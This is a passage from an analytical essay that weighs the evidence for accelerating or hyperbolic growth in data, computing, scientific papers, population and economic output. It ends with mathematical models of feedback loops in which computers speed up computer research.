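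The market research firm IDC publishes a different total, the amount of data that people and machines create or copy each year. It was 64.2 zettabytes in 2020, according to FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data*. Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, gives 6.9 million gigabytes a second for 2025 and forecasts 17.1 million for 2029. Those rates equal about 218 and 540 zettabytes a year.

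If IDC has counted consistently, data creation grew by about 28 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, and its forecast implies growth of about 25 percent a year after that. At these rates, the amount of data created each year doubles roughly every three years. In IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), research manager Adam Wright says that data generation "continues to accelerate". This is true of the number of bytes added each year, but not of the percentage growth rate. Wright also describes the expansion of storage as marked by "uncertainty and restraint".

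Most of the data in IDC's total soon disappears. Less than 2 percent of the data created or copied in 2020 was still stored in 2021. Larini adds that only about a tenth of all generated data is original.

The best recent total for computing covers only AI chips. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Even at the H100's much lower speed for general arithmetic, these chips could do four or five times as much as all the world's computers in 2007. The comparison is rough because the two totals count different kinds of operation.

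Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also reports that new capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The stock is growing faster than any total in the 2007 inventory, although its growth has slowed since the initial surge.

### Digital storage and DNA

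Gillings and colleagues compared digital storage with the information in living things. A byte can encode four nucleotides, the units of DNA, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people alive at the time, at 6.2 billion nucleotides each, would fit into about 10^19 bytes. Digital storage in 2014 was about 500 times larger.

Gillings and colleagues used an estimate that the DNA in all the cells on Earth contains 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, or about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They calculated that digital storage would match this in about 110 years at its current growth rate. That result is correct for growth of 38 percent a year, but at 30 percent, the lower end of their own range, it would take 135 years. They write in their abstract that digital information has already reached "a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere, but by these figures the DNA held more than two quadrillion times as much.

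The comparison also counts copies as new information. An adult has roughly 60 trillion cells, nearly all carrying the same genome, so the biosphere's total counts each person's genome trillions of times. The digital total has a milder form of this problem. Hilbert and López removed repetition within each file but not between files, so a song on a million phones counts a million times. No one has an algorithm that could search all the world's storage for duplicates. The 110-year figure is therefore based on total storage, and the amount of distinct information in either total is unknown.

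*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares rates of information transmission instead of amounts stored. It estimates that organisms exchange about a billion times as many bits per second as human technology does, and that technology could overtake them in around 90 years if its exponential growth continued. Both crossover dates assume a steady growth rate for about a century, much longer than the period their data cover.

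### Why bits are a poor measure of knowledge

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his definition of information. A disk filled with the results of coin tosses holds as much information as a disk of its size can, because no toss helps to predict the next. A mathematical proof may fit into a few thousand bytes even if it took decades to find.

The total depends much more on the type of content than on what anyone learns from it. By Hilbert and López's conversion, one minute of television contains as much information as 7.75 to 19 million written words. A spoken word contains about 750 times as much as a written one, since a recording also captures the speaker's pitch, speed and tone. Replacing a page of instructions with a video of someone reading it aloud would increase the world's stored information without adding to its knowledge. Hilbert and López don't claim to measure knowledge,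 but offer their totals as a basis for further questions, such as which bits people pay attention to and how they value them.

### Three and a half centuries of papers

Scientific publications come closer to measuring knowledge, since each is supposed to contain something new. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the best-known early estimate. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he reported that the number of scientific journals had grown tenfold every half-century, doubling every 15 years, since about 1750, when there were around ten. He counted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed, so his total could never fall.

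Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that this exponential growth was the early part of an S-curve and would not last. If the number of scientists rose another hundredfold, Price wrote, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population".

In *Growth rates of modern science* (2015), Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz tested whether the growth rate had changed over time. They estimated the years when it changed using segmented regression, a version of Nagy and colleagues' two-piece exponential that allows more pieces. Because they had few direct counts for early centuries, they sorted by publication year the works cited in papers from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a large database.

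Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Mutz studied the question again in 2021, in a paper with the same main title. This time they counted publications directly, using four databases.

| What the study counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited works (2015) | To the mid-18th century | Under 1% | Over 70 years |
| Cited works (2015) | To between the world wars | 2–3% | 23–35 years |
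| Cited works (2015) | To 2010 | 8–9% | 8–9 years |
| Publications (2015) | 1980–2012 | 3% | 24 years |
| Publications (2021) | To about 1810 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Publications (2021) | About 1810 to 1880 | 5.6% | 13 years |
| Publications (2021) | About 1880 to 1950 | 3.8% | 19 years |
| Publications (2021) | Since about 1950 | 5.1% | 14 years |

The first three rows are weaker evidence of hyperexponential growth than they appear. The rate roughly triples from each phase to the next, but counting cited works exaggerates acceleration. A paper from 1750 appears in the data only if someone still cited it after 1980, and researchers mostly cite recent work. More of the literature is therefore missing the further back one looks, which makes the later growth look too steep. The 2015 study's direct count of publications from 1980 to 2012 grew by about 3 percent a year, about a third of the rate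 estimated from citations for the decades up to 2010.

In the 2021 study, the growth rate rises, falls and rises again, and it has been slightly lower since 1950 than it was in the early industrial period. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz link these phases to events such as industrialization and the Second World War. A single exponential fitted to the whole record gives annual growth of 4.1 percent and a doubling time of 17.3 years, close to Price's 15 years.

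Several phases of rising growth rates would count as hyperexponential growth, but whether to expect another rise depends on what caused the earlier ones. If the growth of science raised the rate, the rate could keep rising. If wars and new industries raised it, it could next rise or fall, as it did around 1880. The citation data alone would leave this open. The direct counts do not show the successive rises, which makes hyperexponential growth of the literature look unlikely, at least until very recently.

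### More researchers for the same progress

Publication counts also leave out how much each publication contributes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb instead measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They calculated the number of researchers as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

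The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper also reports declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

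The figure for the whole economy is the most open to criticism because it relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in a 2021 online critique that this is a poor measure of innovation. It also reflects how well an economy uses what it has, so it can fall for years in a country that has lost no technology. The criticism does not apply to chips and crops, which Bloom and colleagues measured directly.

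A second reply concerns how research productivity is defined. Bloom and colleagues ask how many researchers it takes to sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, which is the r = 0 case of the growth equation. Percentage growth then falls even if each researcher adds as much as ever. For chips, measuring absolute gains reverses the result, because a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971. Both definitions are valid, but the percentage version is the relevant one for predicting exponential or faster growth, and by that measure the number of researchers needed has risen steeply.

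*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, followed patents and output at US firms over 45 years. It found that patents per researcher had increased and that the relation between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. It attributed the slowdown in growth to changes unrelated to patenting. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, these findings seriously challenge the 2020 paper's claim that ideas are getting harder to find. But patent counts, like paper counts, can mislead, because a firm can file more patents without inventing more. The rise in research effort per percentage point of growth is well established, but its causes are still disputed.

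### Papers written with AI

Since 2022, language models have made papers much easier to produce. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, examined 1.1 million papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated the share of machine-modified text from changes in how often certain words appear. This method works for large collections but cannot identify which individual papers contain such text. The share rose steadily and was highest in computer science, at up to 22 percent.

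The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). Researchers' growing openness about using AI may explain part of the rise, because much AI use has gone unacknowledged. A study of 75,000 papers published since 2023 found that only 76 declared using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those suspected of using them, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026).

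Counts of conference submissions do not depend on disclosure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 papers on its public page for the 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that the 2025 and 2026 editions "had ~800 submissions", which almost certainly means 800 each rather than 800 together. The same document predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 after noting that two similar conferences had grown by 50 and 66 percent, and growth at those rates would take 800 submissions to about 1,200 or 1,300. If 800 were the combined total, each edition would have had about 400 submissions, which would mean no growth in the eight years since 2017, for which the conference directory MyHuiban lists 422.

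Submissions to STOC roughly doubled in a year, after growing by about 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2017 and about 8 percent a year from 2017 to 2025. They doubled despite new rules that limited each author to five papers and required a video explaining each one. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, submissions rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 over three successive editions.

These growth rates are rising, but a single jump after a new tool arrives is as consistent with a one-time increase as with the start of a hyperexponential trend. Submissions are also a less precise measure of research output than publications, because researchers often resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, where they are counted again.

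Some of the extra papers contain important results. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for the field's major conferences is becoming more common. STOC's organizers agree that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems, but they worry that people can now do so without understanding the problem or the solution, and that many mediocre papers will arrive as well. If reviewers can read only so many papers, good results may even reach other researchers more slowly when submissions double. Paper counts were already a crude measure of knowledge when each paper took months of human work, and they are now less reliable.

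### The "knowledge doubling curve"

Many talks and articles about accelerating change cite a curve credited to the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller. In the usual version, human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, now doubles every 13 months, and will soon double every 12 hours. These accounts usually cite Fuller's book *Critical Path* (1981), but their wording comes largely from a 2013 article by David Russell Schilling on the website Industry Tap. Schilling does not define a unit of knowledge or explain how anyone counted such units.

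The writer Robert Anton Wilson popularized a similar series in the early 1980s and attributed it to the French economist Georges Anderla. In this series, the knowledge that existed in the year 1 doubles by 1500, then again by 1750, 1900, 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973. The last three doublings make an eightfold increase in 23 years, but the number of papers published each year roughly tripled over that period. The version credited to Fuller fits the publication record no better, since the yearly output of nineteenth-century science doubled in well under 25 years.

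The 12-hour figure appears to come from *The Toxic Terabyte*, a 2006 IBM paper about data storage. It projected that within four years the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours. Schilling's article applied this to knowledge, but the projection was impossible even for stored data. If storage started at the 2007 total of 300 exabytes and doubled every 12 hours, in less than seven weeks it would need more bits than the Earth has atoms.

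## Population and economic output over thousands of years

Reliable records of machines and publications go back a few centuries at most. To look for acceleration over a longer period, researchers use estimates of population and economic output. Before computers, human brains did nearly all the deliberate information processing on Earth, so population is a rough measure of the total capacity. More people can also produce more ideas, and an idea that lets the land feed more people increases the population further. This feedback loop could cause hyperbolic growth, and estimates of world population follow a hyperbola fairly well until the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether one process or a few separate jumps caused this pattern, and the answer depends on ancient figures that are partly guesswork.

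### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article on population growth in the journal Science. Drawing on game theory, they argued that crowding slows the growth of animal populations because animals compete with one another, but people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger human population might then grow at a higher percentage rate. They modeled the growth rate as rising with a power of the population and estimated that power from population data.

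The data were 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before the singularity, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. This is a hyperbola, with r of about 2 in the general growth equation. The data typically differed from the curve by 7 percent. The singularity fell on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years.

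According to the article, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict this date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula works poorly for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because food production had always kept up with population. Although the article was at least half a joke, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction.

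### When population left the curve

The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. For more than thirty years, however, the formula had predicted too few people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the projected curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population fell behind the curve soon afterwards.

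Population growth had fallen behind the curve much earlier. According to Roodman, the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Matching the formula required growth of only 1.7 percent in 1968, but 2.1 percent by 1980 and 3.6 percent by 1999. Total population was so far above the curve by the 1970s that it stayed above it for about two decades after growth had become too slow.

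Growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer, a change called the demographic transition. Births worldwide peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which also cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that holding families to just over two children would require a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". No world authority introduced one. Some governments tried to limit births, but birth rates also fell in most countries that did not.

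### Kremer's two equations

The 1960 article had a formula but very little economics. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an explanation that needs only two equations:

p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

growth rate of A = gp

In the first equation, p is population, A is the level of technology, y is the income per person at which births and deaths balance, and α measures how much extra output additional workers can produce from a fixed amount of land. The equation expresses Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until income per person falls back to y. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 10 percent better eventually supports 33 percent more people, who are no richer than before.

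The second equation assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, represented by g, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate gp, in proportion to population. By the first equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is gp/(1−α). Doubling the population doubles this rate, which gives the 1960 hyperbola with r equal to 2.

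The first equation has good support for the period before industrialization. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. Countries with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes.

The second equation is more doubtful, because it implies that technology should now be improving much faster than in 1950. Kremer also considered a version in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Even if each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology, the population growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth remains hyperbolic as long as extra output leads to a larger population.

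Kremer tested the model on population estimates that begin in 1 million BC. The annual population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. In three other sets of estimates, the increase was between 0.50 and 0.82 points. Growth in the most recent decades fell below the line. Wars and epidemics had pushed it below the line before, but Kremer attributed the recent shortfall to rising incomes.

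### Regions cut off by the sea

One of Kremer's tests compares regions that had no contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions, which had more people, should have developed technology faster.

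By 1500, the regions with larger populations had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four surviving regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

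The model predicts the size of the differences less accurately. When Kremer set g to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimate of 0.36. That value of g was also about six times higher than the one implied by his world data. Kremer suggested several reasons, including differences in land quality and underestimates of the starting population. Five regions are also a very small sample, and they differed in ways other than size, such as how many local plants and animals people could domesticate.

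The order of the regions is decent evidence that larger populations invent more. It is much weaker evidence for smooth acceleration, because a large region would also rank higher if it had more chances to discover farming and growth was steady before and after that discovery.

### Three later attempts to fit the curve

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for a singularity in population, world output and stock prices. Fitting a simple hyperbola to population put the singularity at about 2078. They then added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches, which moved the date to 2056. After repeating the fit on eight versions of the data, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The version that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different result from the others, and they set it aside. The wave adds three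 adjustable numbers to a formula that already had four, which is a lot for a short population series.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that friction and finite size smooth out any singularity in nature, as when a spinning coin turns faster and faster until friction stops it. On this view, the slowdown in population growth would be a sign that the transition had begun. This is possible, but the theory is hard to refute if both speeding up and slowing down support it. Their stock market forecast is easier to check. They predicted that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, only a little late, but to reach 100,000 on schedule it would then have had to nearly triple in about five years.

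In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that growth is exponential most of the time, and that a faster way of growing starts as a small part of the economy and eventually dominates it. Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to estimates of world output. The first adds four exponentials, and the second combines three and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

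| Growth mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the exponentials because together they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has three. Hanson also found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and thought it only served to make the transition to industry gradual enough.

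Hanson preferred the version with three modes, in which the economy should by now be well on its way to doubling every 6.3 years. In Roodman's data, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also estimated that if another mode arrives and speeds up growth by a factor similar to the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to three weeks. This estimate relies on only three earlier increases in speed, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

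Roodman's model, which produced the date of 2047, allows for chance. An event such as the Black Death reduces output, and the smaller economy then grows more slowly, whereas a simple hyperbola treats a disaster as an error that doesn't affect later growth. Roodman fitted the model to output since 10,000 BC and simulated thousands of possible paths from the 2019 level. Output reached infinity in nearly all of them, with a median year of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median year.

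Roodman tested the model by refitting it to only the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the simulations. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. Random errors would not cluster like this. The model underestimated the industrial takeoff and has overestimated growth in recent decades. The straight line on Roodman's chart implies growth of about 6.4 percent in 2019 and 8.5 percent in 2026, but actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

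### One process or several jumps

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel found very little evidence for this. He thinks the data show that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but reveal almost nothing about earlier trends.

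Roodman replied that strict proportionality, which means an r of 2, is the wrong test because any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Roodman's estimate for world output amounts to an r of about 1.55, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that population and surplus output per person both grew hyperbolically until 1973. Multiplying two such hyperbolas gives a curve with an r of 1.5, which is one reason to expect a value near Roodman's.

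Roodman is right about the mathematics, but an r above 1 does not rule out jumps. Fitting this formula to an economy that grew slowly, jumped, and then grew steadily at a higher rate also gives an r above 1.

Kremer's population figures, grouped into longer periods, give some support to both sides.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
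| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1900 | 0.54% | 130 years |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 79 years |
| 1950–1990 | 1.9% | 37 years |

Growth in the first millennium AD does not fit a single process well. The world had more than three times as many people in the year 1 as in 1000 BC, so by Kremer's equations the growth rate should have more than tripled. Instead it fell by almost two-thirds. Epidemics and collapsing empires may explain this, but a slowdown lasting a thousand years is hard to attribute to chance. The rows after 1000 are difficult to explain with sudden jumps between steady growth rates, because growth was already speeding up between 1500 and 1750, before there were many factories, and kept speeding up for two more centuries. To fit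 this gradual acceleration, Hanson needed either a fourth exponential or a very gradual transition.

*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) argues for a single process by plotting one divided by world output. A hyperbola with r equal to 2 becomes a falling straight line on this chart, and the data lie close to such a line from the year 1 until the early 1900s. The paper concludes that there were never separate eras of stagnation and growth. But output has risen about a hundredfold since 1820, so the period since then takes up only roughly the bottom tenth of the chart's height, where a change in growth would be hard to see.

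Growth in individual regions can look much more like a jump. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that population in northern South America grew by 0.8 percent a century for more than nine thousand years. About 3,575 years ago, growth rose to 11 percent a century, roughly 13 times faster. The fitted model consists of two exponentials with a break between them, so it would show a break even if growth had risen gradually, though such a large difference is hard to dismiss. Local jumps at different dates could also add up to a smooth curve for the world.

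Kremer objected more generally that theories with jumps seldom predict when a jump will happen, and that they treat most of history as stagnation even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass during that time. An abrupt rise in living standards also doesn't require a separate cause. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a single model in which technology raises population for thousands of years with little effect on living standards, until consumption per person rises dramatically.

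The single process could also explain why acceleration stopped. A report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Roodman did his work, dates the change to about 1880, when rising output in the richest countries stopped leading to more children. Output per person in those countries has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year since about 1900. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because world population did. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots the time the world economy took to double, which fell toward zero along a nearly straight line until about 1960 and then stopped following that line.

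On this account, growth will not accelerate again unless something replaces the lost link between higher output and more inventors, as AI labour might. If history consists of separate jumps, another one is possible, but the dates of two or three earlier jumps are a poor basis for predicting when it would come. Neither view justifies treating 2047 as a forecast.

### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

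Most of these studies rely on the same few sources. A 1978 atlas by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones supplied most of Kremer's figures for years before 1900. They wrote of their estimates for early periods that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roman and Chinese censuses inform estimates for roughly the last two thousand years. Estimates for years before about 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology.

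Estimates of ancient population can differ by a factor of about twelve. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while the ecologist Edward Deevey gave 86.5 million in 1960. In Deevey's figures, the growth rate after 4000 BC is less than a sixth of the rate over the preceding four thousand years, so growth slowed rather than accelerated. Yet Kremer's test gives almost the same slope with either source. Since such different ancient figures hardly change the slope, it must come mostly from recent centuries.

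Kremer answered that the relation between population and growth also holds in samples that end long before the Industrial Revolution, provided that long periods are weighted more heavily than short ones. He also pointed out that growth in ancient times was certainly tiny, even if nobody knows the exact rate. This is true of the long-run average. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in the year 1, it grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year. Starting from 1 million would raise this to 0.051 percent, and starting from 10 million would lower it to 0.028 percent. Growth since 1900 has been far faster than any of these rates. Errors in the population estimates matter much more for the path between the two dates, which is needed to tell smooth acceleration from jumps.

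A related objection is that scholars filled gaps in the record by assuming a growth rate, so a curve fitted to the figures partly reproduces that assumption. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that all population statistics for past centuries come from statistical models. Kremer replied that filling gaps with steady exponential growth would make acceleration harder to find. He added that McEvedy and Jones imagined surges after major inventions followed by plateaus, which is not his theory. This counts against the charge that the data are biased towards a hyperbola, but evidence of jumps in these figures may also reflect what the compilers expected.

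Figures for ancient output add little information beyond population estimates. To build the series that Hanson used, the economist Brad DeLong (1998) started from population estimates and, for early periods, inferred output per person from the rate of population growth. Roodman's first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates in DeLong's data rise roughly in line with both population and output, but these are largely the same finding. A copy of DeLong's paper published by Equitable Growth warns that agreement between estimates does not make them correct. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which uses accelerating growth in a wider argument about the importance of this century, calls the fit with past data reasonable but ambiguous.

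### Charts of major events

Other charts of accelerating history use turning points, such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer, instead of population or output. They plot the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. In the best-known example, published by Kurzweil, both axes are logarithmic and the points fall near a straight line that leads to the present. Johansen and Sornette describe a similar argument by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who found that the epochs of history shorten by a regular ratio as they approach the present.

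The result depends on who picks the events. People know the recent past in more detail, so they may count the personal computer and the internet separately but treat the spread of pottery as one event. If someone picks about the same number of events from the last 100 years, the 900 years before that, and the 9,000 years before that, the points will lie near a straight line whatever the true pace of change. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that such a chart always places the singularity at the time the chart is drawn, so one drawn in 1900 would have placed it in 1900.

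Kurzweil responded to the accusation that he chose events to suit his theory by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The points still fell near the line. This is a good answer to the accusation, but all fifteen compilers could share a bias toward recent events.

Kurzweil took the lists largely from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had drawn a different conclusion from them in 2002. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, which put the fastest change at about the present, with a slowdown to follow. Sandberg therefore lists Modis among those who see the singularity as the midpoint of an S-curve. Modis later criticized Kurzweil for extending exponential trends indefinitely when natural growth processes level off.

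Modis's method has a similar weakness. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event added multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a shorter gap means a larger gain in complexity. A list with more milestones toward the present will therefore show accelerating complexity, even if the only reason is that its compiler knew more about recent history. The S-curve fitted to such a list is no more reliable than Kurzweil's line.

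## Feedback loops that could make growth accelerate

In Kremer's account of world population, growth accelerated because more people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people, until richer families began to have fewer children. Computers could create a similar feedback loop because people use them to design better computers and, more recently, better AI. Researchers have modeled this loop mathematically since at least 1985. In these models, small differences in the assumptions determine whether growth fades, accelerates for a while, or heads toward a finite-time singularity.

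### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the speed of computation that a given amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With a and b as constants, the first version of the model is:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

More knowledge makes computers proportionally better, and better computers produce knowledge proportionally faster. If W is the amount of knowledge and a and b are the constants of proportionality, then dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. A feedback loop therefore doesn't have to make the percentage growth rate rise.

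Kurzweil obtained acceleration by adding N, the resources that people devote to computing. The second equation becomes dW/dt = bNV, so the growth rate of W is abN. He assumed that N grows exponentially, so the growth rate also rises exponentially and W grows double-exponentially. The acceleration in this version comes entirely from the growth of N, which Kurzweil assumed and did not explain.

The model also overstates how much spending speeds up the growth of knowledge. If N rises tenfold, knowledge should grow ten times as fast. But Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind computer chips grew 18-fold from the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about the same rate. Kurzweil's own data also conflict with the model. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century calculations per second per $1,000, the growth rate doubles only about every 57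 years. Under his equations, that would mean resources for computing grew by just 1.2 percent a year, which is far too little for an industry that barely existed in 1940.

Kurzweil's second route to a double exponential compares knowledge to a network such as the internet. He argued that the value of a network to each of its n users rises with the logarithm of n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. Applying this to knowledge, W, gives dW/dt = W + W log W, so W grows double-exponentially. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the value of a network as proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, since the internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. Metcalfe's rule would give dW/dt = W², whose solution is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.

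Kurzweil knew that W reaches a singularity if its growth rate is proportional to any power of W above 1, but he preferred the double exponential because matter and energy are finite and because it matched the data. Neither reason is strong, because finite resources also rule out endless double exponential growth, and even endless exponential growth, while a hyperbola fits the data about as well.

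### Computers that design computers

Kurzweil described V = aW as a cautious assumption, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models this multiplication with V = exp(W), so that each equal addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V) by the same factor. If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, W grows at a rate proportional to V. In suitable units this gives dV/dt = V², and the solution, V = 1/(1 − t), is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1.

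Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, had described this kind of loop more than a decade earlier. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the usual, simpler version from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose human researchers take two years to double computing speed. When computers take over the research, the first doubling still takes two years, but the computers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, and if the times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

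Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also considered what the machine researchers would cost. He assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years. In his equations, c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

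dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 is (ln 2)/4, which produces the four-year halving when c is 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R, and the c² term makes the growth hyperbolic. If R is 1, the spending would double the research community in a year at the starting prices, and c becomes infinite (the singularity) after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years. With a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

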